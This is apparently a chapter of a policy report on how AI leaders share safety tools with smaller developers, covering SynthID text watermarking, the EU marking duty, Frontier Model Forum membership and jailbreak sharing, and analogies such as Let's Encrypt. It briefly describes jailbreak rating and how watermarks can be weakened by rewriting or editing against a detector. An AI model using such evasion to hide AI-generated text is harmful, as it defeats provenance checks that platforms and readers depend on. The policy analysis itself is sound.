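Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the text version, SynthID-Text. A language model writes by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each token) and then drawing one at random. SynthID-Text changes only the draw:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can work out again.
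2. From the seed, it gives every possible next word a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.
3. It draws the entrants according to the model's own probabilities. A three-round tournament has eight entrants, and a likely word may enter several times.
4. It pairs the entrants at random. In each pair, the word with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random choice breaks ties.
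5. The last word left becomes the next word of the text, and the software starts again with a new seed.

*Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*, from Science News Explores, gives the example of a model naming a fruit. The key may give "lychee" a high score, but "mango" is more likely to win the tournament because it enters more often.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the scores for each word in a text and averages them. Text written without the key averages about 0.5, because scores of 0 and 1 are equally common. Watermarked text averages more, because its words won the tournament.

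With two words in each match, the tournament leaves every word's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible seeds. To check whether users noticed a difference, Google DeepMind sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to the ordinary one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02 percent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions also found no significant difference in quality. This is good evidence that watermarking doesn't annoy ordinary users, although thumbs ratings are a crude measure. Dathathri and colleagues concede that watermarking makes a model's answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied.

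Watermarking also adds little computing time. On a model with seven billion parameters, a 30-round tournament raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57 percent, and the percentage increase shrinks as models grow. According to Google's *SynthID*, a guide for developers, the code is included in a widely used free library and the model needs no retraining. A challenger's tooling and running costs for marking alone are therefore close to zero.

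### How much text a detector needs

In a simplified watermark with one round, words score an average of 0.5 in unmarked text and 0.55 in marked text. A score that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over N words has a standard error of 0.5/√N. With 400 words, the standard error is 0.025, so an average of 0.55 is 2 standard errors above chance. With 1,600 words, the standard error is halved, so the same average is 4 standard errors above chance.

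The last column of the table gives the share of marked texts that a detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of unmarked ones.

| Words | Standard error | Distance from chance | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 standard error | 9% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 2 standard errors | 37% |
| 1,600 | 0.0125 | 4 standard errors | 95% |

Doubling the distance from chance takes four times as much text, so watermarks are hard to detect in short texts. A detector could catch more of them by accepting more false alarms, but a false alarm may lead a teacher to accuse an honest student. For that reason, *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a competing watermark, uses a calculation like this one instead of Google's trained detector.

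The strength of the mark also depends on how much choice the model has. If the two words in a match differ, the winner scores 0 only when both words do, so it averages 0.75. If both entries are the same word, the winner averages 0.5. The overall average is therefore 0.55 when one match in five is between different words. In a factual passage where only one match in twenty is between different words, the average falls to 0.5125, and the detector needs 16 times as many words for the same confidence. Android Authority repeats Anthropic's example of a sentence that gives the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work as "Principia…", where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Larger models also tend to be more certain of the next word, so their text may become harder to mark as they improve.

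More rounds, or layers, help detection because each one gives every word another score. If a second layer averaged 0.54 in marked text, the combined average of 0.545 over 400 words would be about 2.5 standard errors above chance instead of 2. Each further layer adds less, because the words that survive the early rounds are increasingly alike, which leaves less to choose between. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline affects all existing layered watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities, and reports that weakening each layer makes the whole watermark easier to detect. Google DeepMind generally used 30 layers in its experiments.

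### Metadata and the effects of editing

Developers can also attach a record of where a file came from. The main standard for these records, which are known as Content Credentials, comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A record can state which tool made the file and when, and describe later edits. A cryptographic signature lets a reader check who issued the record and whether anyone has tampered with it.

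A C2PA record carries more information than a watermark but is easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploading, resizing or converting a file, or taking a screenshot of it, can destroy the record. An image watermark is part of the picture and is more likely to survive these changes, so OpenAI uses both.

Plain text has no room for such a record, and of the two, only a watermark survives copying and pasting. It also survives cropping and changes to a few words. Google warns that thoroughly rewriting or translating a text can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Someone who wants to hide the source can ask another model to rewrite the text, so a watermark is less reliable against them than against careless users.

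Both methods can also mislead when a person and a model work on the same text. Some writers fear that if they ask Claude to proofread their prose, a detector will attribute it to Claude. Anthropic replies that only the corrections carry the pattern, and that a detected mark shows Claude may have processed a text but doesn't prove Claude wrote it.

### The value of other adopters

A watermark detector finds only the output of generators that embed the watermark, so each new adopter makes the detector more useful to everybody. A safety classifier, by contrast, gives a challenger the same protection whether or not its rivals install one.

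Suppose that half the images on a social network are AI-generated, that participating developers made 40 percent of those, and that the detector makes no mistakes. Of every 100 images, 20 are marked AI images, 30 are unmarked AI images and 50 are genuine. An unmarked image therefore has a 37.5 percent chance of being AI-generated. If participation rises to 90 percent, the chance falls to about 9 percent. Later adopters matter most here, because going from 80 to 90 percent participation lowers the chance by nearly 8 points, compared with about 4 points for going from 40 to 50 percent.

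Such network effects help a leader persuade others to join, but most of the benefit goes to platforms, journalists and the public. The developer that adds the mark may lose customers who want text nobody can trace to a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that many image generators have little incentive to adopt provenance standards. Forgers can move to the generators that don't adopt them, so the unmarked images may include the most harmful ones.

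Persuading developers to adopt a watermark can't ensure that text from open-weight models carries it. As with a classifier, anyone who downloads the model can leave the watermark off, because SynthID-Text is an optional setting in the software that generates the text. Dathathri and colleagues list this as a limitation. People can also use downloaded models to rewrite watermarked text from other companies' models, which can weaken the watermark.

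### Choosing keys and detectors

A leader that shares a watermark has to decide whether adopters should use the same key. According to Google's guide, models can share a key and a detector if they use the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and if the detector is trained on text from all of them. One check then covers every participant, but it doesn't reveal which company's model wrote the text. A leaked key would also let outsiders forge the whole group's watermark. A challenger with a different tokenizer couldn't simply adopt the shared key and detector.

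Separate keys limit the damage from a leak and identify a text's source, but a reader who doesn't know the source has to test for every key. If 20 developers each have a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate, a human-written text has about an 18 percent chance of triggering at least one. To bring that chance down to 1 percent, each detector could wrongly flag only 1 text in 2,000. In the one-layer example, each detector would then need about 2,400 words, up from 1,600, to catch 95 percent of marked texts.

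Anthropic and Google share a watermarking method, but Anthropic has chosen a separate key and does not share a detector with Google. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, only someone with Anthropic's detector key can check a text for Claude's pattern.

The releaser can keep the detector private, let people query it online or publish it. Publishing is risky for SynthID-Text because the detector needs the key, and Google warns that anyone with the key settings could easily copy the mark. As with a published classifier, attackers could also use their own copy of the detector to edit a text until the mark was no longer detected. Detection therefore usually remains a club good, even though the marking method is a public good.

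Leaders have gradually opened their detectors for images and sound. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that Google first tested its SynthID Detector with journalists and media professionals, then opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the detector recognises images, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI. OpenAI's own public checker covers only content from OpenAI's tools.

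Text is harder for the public to check. The 2025 version of Google's detector accepted text, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*, but the description of the new public version doesn't mention text. Anthropic was still planning an online detection service in August 2026, according to iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026). A challenger that adopts the text method may therefore produce marks that few people can read, which would reduce the benefit to its reputation.

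### Adopters by October 2026

In May 2026, *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (Richardson and Kohli, 2026) announced several outside adopters and reported that Google itself had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. The table combines that list of adopters with the companies' later announcements, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID* (Sood, 2026), and an overview by InfoQ (2026).

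| Developer | What it has adopted | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in images, video, audio and text; C2PA in a growing number of media tools | From 2023 |
| OpenAI | C2PA in images | From 2024 |
| OpenAI | SynthID in images, then audio | May and July 2026 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text; C2PA in generated files where supported | Models launched from 2 August 2026 |
| Nvidia | SynthID in video from its Cosmos models | By May 2026 |
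| ElevenLabs (synthetic voices) | SynthID in audio | June 2026 |
| Kakao (South Korean internet company) | SynthID | Announced May 2026 |
| Meta | C2PA in AI-generated media | By August 2026 |
| Apple | SynthID | Announced October 2026 as coming "soon" |

The shared watermark has spread further in public than any shared classifier or test suite, but mostly among leaders and large companies. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three developers with failing safety grades, aren't on Google's lists of partners, although the lists may be incomplete and they may use other marks. C2PA has more than 6,000 members and affiliates, according to The Next Web, but joining the coalition doesn't commit a company to marking everything it generates.

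### The European marking duty

Some of this adoption was a response to law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video they generate in machine-readable form, where technically feasible. This requirement applies to many challengers that are not subject to the heavier rules for models with systemic risk. Very short text is exempt, according to Information Age, and models released before August have a transition period, according to DesignRush. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

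A code of practice sets out how to comply, separate from the code whose safety chapter covers dangerous capabilities. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026 (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Signatories make commitments on detection as well as marking (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*), but the code prescribes no single technique, according to Tech Policy Press. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still mark its output. Almost 200 companies had signed by late July, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026).

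The clearest voluntary cases are Google's own early marking and OpenAI's use of C2PA from 2024, although both companies could foresee European rules. OpenAI added SynthID to images less than three months before the duty took effect, and ElevenLabs adopted it even closer to the date, so it is harder to tell whether they did so voluntarily or to prepare for the law.

The law's influence on text is much clearer. SynthID-Text had been free for 21 months when the duty began, yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced that it was marking its chatbot's text. Anthropic announced this in August 2026, citing the European rules. OpenAI followed on 5 October for text in the EU, "to comply with the EU AI Act". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that Anthropic disclosed the change in a help-centre update, and took this as a sign of compliance rather than a new feature. Anthropic marks text worldwide,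 however, and users cannot turn the mark off.

These two companies didn't mark text while marking was optional, even though free code was available, but the code gave Anthropic a tested method when marking became compulsory. OpenAI had reportedly delayed because of false positives and competitive risk, and cheaper tools address neither concern. A legal requirement that also applies to OpenAI's rivals in Europe reduces the competitive risk, because customers there who dislike marked text have fewer lawful alternatives.

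## Setting the membership rules of an industry body

Leaders share some of their safety work only with members of industry bodies, so the rules for joining determine which challengers benefit. The best established of these bodies is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026 the Forum still had the same six members, according to its executive director's testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). A month later, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, though this leaves out DeepSeek and other Chinese companies.

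Members of the Frontier Model Forum fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. A challenger that applies for membership is therefore in effect asking its competitors to admit it.

### Six conditions for joining

An industry body can admit only companies that already follow a safety norm, or it can admit companies that promise to follow one later. The first rule is harder on a challenger that is short of money, because the challenger has to pay for compliance before it gets any benefit from membership. The conditions below come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page as it stood in 2024. The Forum still tied membership to frontier capability in September 2026, but it may have changed the other conditions.

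An applicant must first show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Suppose the best model of September 2025 scored 60 on a set of benchmarks and the best of September 2026 scores 75. A challenger applying in September 2026 only has to beat 60, so its model can be almost a year behind the best one. The Forum chose this loose definition to include more companies. But a challenger applying a year later would have to beat 75.

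This is probably the most expensive condition to meet. It has nothing to do with safety, so it doesn't reward compliance and isn't a prerequisite for it. A developer two years behind the frontier can't meet it, however good its practices are. The Forum also accepts results of assessments for high-risk capabilities as evidence, so a model's skill at hacking could help its developer qualify.

The easiest condition to meet is a public acknowledgement that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society. A challenger could post one in an afternoon without changing anything it does, so it could meet this condition before it complies with safety requirements. The statement might hurt the challenger later if a customer or a court held the company to it.

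An applicant must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. A safety framework would meet this requirement, and a challenger that has signed the European Code or falls under California's law already has to write one. The requirement rewards publishing a policy, which is only the first step towards following it. xAI has published a framework, so this requirement doesn't explain why it is outside the Forum.

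The condition on release reviews is more demanding. An applicant must provide evidence that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their life and that these assessments can delay or suspend a launch. Of the six conditions, only this one directly exposes a challenger to the cost of delay. It rewards compliance because a company must have the reviews in place before it joins. But the Forum requires only that reviews can delay or suspend a launch, so a company whose reviews have never done so might still qualify.

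The applicant must show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. This requirement also favors companies that already do this. But the Forum sets no minimum amount of support, so a challenger might meet the requirement cheaply by giving researchers free access to its model.

Finally, a member commits to taking part in the Forum's workshops and other activities, and to funding its safety work for at least three years. This requirement doesn't depend on how safe the company's models are. The Forum doesn't appear to publish its fees, but whatever they are, a three-year commitment is harder for a start-up whose money may run out in 18 months than for Microsoft.

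Together, the conditions mostly reward companies that already comply. In the earlier example, compliance without shared tools cost a challenger $50 million and brought it $35 million in benefits. Membership would have to be worth more than $15 million to change that challenger's decision, and the challenger would also need a frontier model to join. If free tools had already cut the cost to $34 million, it would comply whether or not it could join.

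The Forum's list of conditions doesn't cover what happens if a member later stops meeting them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all belong to the Forum directly or through a parent company, have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause work, according to the reviewers whose grades Axios reported. They may still have reviews that can delay a launch, so they haven't necessarily broken a condition. But the Forum seems to have made no public comment on the changes, and a challenger could conclude that new members are held to a stricter standard than existing ones.

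### Guidance for everyone

The Frontier Model Forum publishes much that any challenger can use. Its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. They cover subjects such as the components of a safety framework, biological safety tests, third-party assessments and security for AI agents. A challenger writing its first framework can borrow structure and vocabulary from them. The Future Society estimated that documentation and a quality system cost about €360,000 for a small model, and this guidance should save part of that. It doesn't replace the test questions, trained classifiers or specialists a challenger also needs.

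One of the more practical releases is a method for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The combined score puts the jailbreak in a tier. Suppose a challenger with two engineers has two jailbreaks to fix. One takes an expert weeks to find and yields a useless fragment of code, while the other is a pasted sentence that unlocks help with every stage of an attack. The ratings give the engineers a reason to fix the pasted sentence first, and shared terms for explaining that choice to customers.

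Nobody yet knows how well the ratings work. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar scores and whether the scores match real differences in risk. It invited outside comments until December 21, 2026, and will review them in consultation with its members. Executives from five members praised the framework in the announcement. Nobody from Meta did, although there is no confirmed report that Meta has left the Forum.

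### Reports that only members receive

The Forum's private exchange of information is worth more to a developer than its public guidance. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to poison training data;
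- threats, such as the identity and methods of people who try to break into a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks or to act autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary. If a member's testers find a way past its biology filter, they can send the prompts to the other members, who can try them on their own models and fix the weakness before attackers find it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the agreement allows recipients to use what they learn for nine purposes, all related to safety and security, such as generating training data to close a known safety gap. It would be hard to prove that a company had also used a report to improve its product.

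This exchange lowers the cost of keeping safeguards up to date, which free tools do little to reduce. Suppose each of the six members finds 20 serious attacks a year, ten of which nobody else has found. Each member could then learn from the exchange about 50 attacks that it would otherwise have missed. A challenger outside the Forum would have to discover those 50 itself or learn about them when somebody used them.

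Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop guidance and evaluation data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity, the areas where the free classifiers are weakest. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gives no example or figure, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvements were.

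There are good reasons to keep such a group small. A collection of working jailbreaks is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. If each recipient had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the collection in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 11 percent with six recipients and 45 percent with 30. The Forum adds that companies share less when they fear a report will help a competitor or expose them to a lawsuit or a regulator's penalty.

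But a small group leaves some of the most exposed services without help, since a challenger may still have a weakness that members fixed months ago. The Forum seems to accept part of this argument. In February 2026 it announced that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. It also hopes to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. No outside company has been publicly named as a participant, and a challenger well behind the frontier would presumably be among the last to join.

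### Keeping competitors from copying

Members have also used the Forum against some of their challengers. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial when a competitor does it at scale in breach of the stronger model's terms of service.

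OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude in this way. An anonymous source told the reporters that US officials estimated the copying cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The American companies had not shown how much of the Chinese developers' progress depended on copying.

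The Frontier Model Forum presents copying as a safety problem. Its *Adversarial Distillation* warns that a copy can reproduce a model's core abilities without its safeguards, and Meserole told Congress that anyone can misuse such a copy once its developer releases it openly. The danger is plausible, and companies in other industries also share information about attacks on their systems. But detecting copying also protects the members' profits, and the safety argument alone would equally support giving better safeguards to the developers of the copies. There is no sign that the members have offered the three Chinese companies access to the Forum's reports of new attacks.

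This doesn't hurt challengers that train their own models, but it raises training costs for those that rely on copying and may make them less willing to cooperate with the leaders on anything else. DeepSeek has one of the failing safety grades, so it is among the companies a campaign to spread safety norms would most need to reach. In the Forum's terms, however, it is closer to a threat than to a future member.

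### An open alliance and a planned authority

Other bodies have very different entry requirements. The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members within days of starting in July 2026, while the Forum has admitted two companies since its founding. An organisation that grows so fast can hardly have examined each member's release reviews, so membership is weak evidence that a company is careful. Circulating working jailbreaks among 120 companies would also be riskier than circulating them among the Forum's six. But membership does let a challenger join the discussions about what all members should be doing.

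Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stricter body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Public reporting shows only that the authority is planned, despite a claim on one aggregator that it has already started.

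The authority's model is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under government supervision. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the authority would do. It would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members think the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, lacks the resources to do enough testing.

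The authority's scope and membership rules are also undecided. The authority would set the thresholds that determine which models need an assessment. The planners don't expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that developers of open models will have little say in its standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and officials sometimes create new bodies to respond to public worry.

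The comparison with FINRA makes the plan sound stronger than it is. A US brokerage firm generally has to belong to FINRA to do business with the public, so expulsion can put it out of business. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three developers had wanted federal oversight for their authority too, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. She adds that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have. If no law backs the authority, a challenger could ignore its standards and keep selling unless customers or insurers began to insist on them.

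### How a standard can hurt a rival

The fear of a barrier to entry has a well-known basis in economics. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs more. The rivals then have to charge more or produce less, which lets the company raise its own price. The company doesn't need to drive anyone out of business, and it avoids the losses of selling below cost to ruin a competitor.

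Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new safety standard costs every developer $20 million a year. The leader sells a billion units of service, so the standard adds 2 cents to the cost of each. The challenger sells 200 million units, so it adds 10 cents. If the challenger raises its price to stay in business and the market price rises by 6 cents, the leader takes in an extra $60 million on the same sales and spends $20 million on the standard, for a gain of $40 million. The challenger recovers only 6 of its extra 10 cents per unit and is $8 million worse off.

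Suppose the leader gives away tools that cut the challenger's cost of meeting the standard to $8 million, or 4 cents a unit. If the market price again rises by 60 percent of the challenger's added cost, it goes up by 2.4 cents, and the leader's gain falls from $40 million to $4 million. A leader that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would therefore be working against its own aim by helping them comply. Free tools are some evidence against that motive, but only for the costs they reduce. A leader could give away cheap classifiers while pushing for a standard that requires months of delay or large teams of specialists.

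Companies have captured standards before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court let a plastic conduit manufacturer's antitrust claim stand against a steel conduit maker that had helped pack a fire-safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit. The vote kept plastic conduit out of an electrical code that many governments adopted as law. Some of the steel companies' concern about fire safety may have been genuine, but they also had a commercial interest in excluding a competing product.

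The founders of the AI bodies reply that their rules would spare small companies. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a government-backed standards body whose board would have a majority of independent experts and include representatives of open-source developers. As TechCentral reported, developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Hassabis expected developers to want the tests because being classed as frontier would be a "prestige kind of asset".

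This answer is fair for a ten-person start-up but less convincing for a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would go from no obligations to all of them with its next model. An exempt company also gets none of the prestige. Hassabis hoped that passing the tests would soon become a condition of selling in the United States. If that happened, a standard written mostly by the leading companies could legally bar a competitor from that market.

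For now, the charge fits future bodies better than the Frontier Model Forum. Companies outside the Forum can release whatever they like and can follow or ignore most of its published advice. The main harm to them is that they don't receive members' reports of new attacks. The Forum could still raise outsiders' costs indirectly if regulators used its guidance to decide what counts as "state of the art" under the European Code.

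### Competitors in the same room

Antitrust law limits what members of an industry body can agree on. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide.

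The complaint concerns the endorsements that followed Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing down, along with a July statement by senior employees of several developers about the pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't challenge the Forum or its membership rules. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work for safety, and object only to what they call "collective restraint". These are allegations, and public statements of agreement are weaker evidence of a deal than a signed contract. But a concern for safety would not automatically protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding even though the engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

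The companies disagreed about how much legal protection they needed. Amodei wrote that the government should issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Legal uncertainty has already limited what Forum members tell each other about distillation, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share.

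The same law can help a challenger that wants to join. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news agency whose by-laws let its members obstruct applications from their own competitors. The agency's news was a club good much like the Forum's reports of attacks. A developer that met every published condition and was still refused could cite that case, although it would probably have to show that its exclusion harmed competition and not only its own business. Published, objective conditions protect the members from such a claim and let a challenger see what it has to do to join.

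Chinese critics see the companies' cooperation as a way to exclude others in advance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily calling the proposed slowdown a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China Daily is a state newspaper, and the Chinese government has its own developers to promote. Still, Amodei wrote in his essay that he hoped to widen the American lead over China, so a Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that the leading companies wanted it as a member.

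### Signing first and complying later

Six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026 and are putting the safeguards in place afterwards, which is the opposite order from the Forum's. The accord provides for regular meetings, and the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3 to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

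By December 31, 2026, each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the same date, each was to announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls were due by January 31, 2027. The companies would also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

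SpaceX signed the accord for the maker of Grok, a developer that the Forum had not reached. The accord's deadlines are also more specific than anything in the Forum's list. But SpaceX is not a small challenger, and the fixed costs of auditors and board committees would be a heavy burden for one. The signatories get no tools or reports of attacks in return. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency announced in November 2026 that Mistral and six other companies had signed a common text on AI safety, likewise without giving a timetable or penalties. Promises of this kind are easy to make, so their effect depends on whether somebody checks that they are kept.

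Meetings with officials may discourage the companies from discussing prices or launch dates, but a government invitation doesn't by itself exempt competitors from antitrust law. If the meetings produce detailed common standards, developers outside the accord will complain, as with the planned authority, that a few large companies wrote the rules.

### Rules that would let challengers in

A body that wanted more challengers could start by basing its fee on revenue. A flat fee of $1 million is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 2 percent for one with $50 million. If both paid 0.01 percent, the smaller company would pay $5,000. Its staff would still have to attend the workshops and act on the reports, which could be a greater burden than the fee for a company with three safety engineers.

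An associate tier could give smaller developers access to part of the information exchange. They might agree to keep reports confidential and receive each one after the full members had fixed the weakness it describes, say after 30 days. The delay would reduce the damage from a leak, and associates would still learn of many attacks sooner than they would on their own. Existing members may hesitate because companies that join at a low fee would benefit from research that others paid for.

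Rules for expelling members are harder to write. Customers have little reason to trust the members of a body that never expels anyone, but letting members vote out a competitor invites a lawsuit. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expulsion from a buying cooperative is not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need. A safety body with the only good supply of attack reports might fit that exception, so it would be wise to publish its grounds for expulsion and let outsiders decide each case.

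The effects in the table are predictions from the costs and incentives above, since no AI industry body has tried most of these options for long.

| Design choice | Option | Likely effect on challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry threshold | Frontier capability | Keeps out careful developers that are well behind; gives no reward for safety alone |
| Entry threshold | Proven safety practice at any level of capability | Gives smaller developers a reason to comply, but they must pay before they benefit |
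| Entry threshold | A promise with dated milestones | Brings challengers in earliest; changes little if nobody checks the milestones |
| Fee by size | The same fee for all | Falls hardest on small developers |
| Fee by size | A share of revenue | Almost removes the fee as an obstacle; large members may want more control in return |
| Associate tier | Delayed attack reports, no vote | Lowers running cost; leaves associates following rules they didn't write |
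| Associate tier | Delayed attack reports and a vote on standards | Also makes it harder for leaders to write rules that only they can afford |
| Public outputs | Guidance only | Saves planning and paperwork; leaves most of the tooling cost |
| Public outputs | Guidance, tests and data that are safe to release | Cuts tooling cost even for developers that never join, and so weakens one reason to join |
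| Expulsion | None | Lets challengers join with little risk; makes membership a poor signal to customers |
| Expulsion | By vote of the members | Lets leaders threaten a competitor; may deter applicants |
| Expulsion | On published grounds, decided by outsiders | Makes membership worth more to careful challengers and riskier for careless ones |

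## What shared safety technology achieved in other industries

AI developers have shared safety tools for only a few years, so older industries offer longer records of what such sharing can do. Five cases are close enough to compare: free certificates for websites, software that matches images of abuse and terrorism, the chemical industry's safety codes, peer review among nuclear power companies, and American help securing other countries' nuclear weapons. The important details in each case are which cost fell, who accepted the help and how quickly, what other pressures they faced, and what the sharer gained.

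### Let's Encrypt

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so nobody in between can read or alter it. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a signed file in which a certificate authority confirms that the site controls its domain name. In 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single site, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*. Installing a certificate often took an administrator more than an hour and had to be repeated every year or so.

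Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated the work. Its server typically gives the site a random value to post at a particular address, checks that it is there, and issues a certificate valid for 90 days. Software run by the site handles the request and every renewal. People from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan built the system, with early money from technology companies such as Cisco and Akamai. In January 2019 its certificates covered 155 million domain names. Its 2018 budget was $3 million, or about two cents for each of those names.

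Free options existed before Let's Encrypt. StartCom, another certificate authority, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, though it charged to cancel them. DANE, a free method that needed no certificate authority, dates from 2012 but attracted almost no websites because browsers would have had to support it first. Let's Encrypt's certificates worked in nearly every browser from the start. Automation reduced the work of maintaining certificates as well as their price. Before Let's Encrypt, site owners let about 20 percent of trusted certificates lapse, whereas only 2.9 percent of Let's Encrypt renewals come after the old certificate has expired.

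The small sites that had been least able to pay used Let's Encrypt most. Among sites with HTTPS, it supplied certificates to 5 percent of the thousand most popular and 35 percent of the top million. Aertsen, Korczyński and Moura (2016) found in *No domain left behind* that Let's Encrypt was already reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year. Many owners of small sites never made a decision to adopt it, because about 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, built it into their services. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) found in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* that HTTPS adoption was associated with cost and with free, automatic support from a host, but that a site's age did little to predict it.

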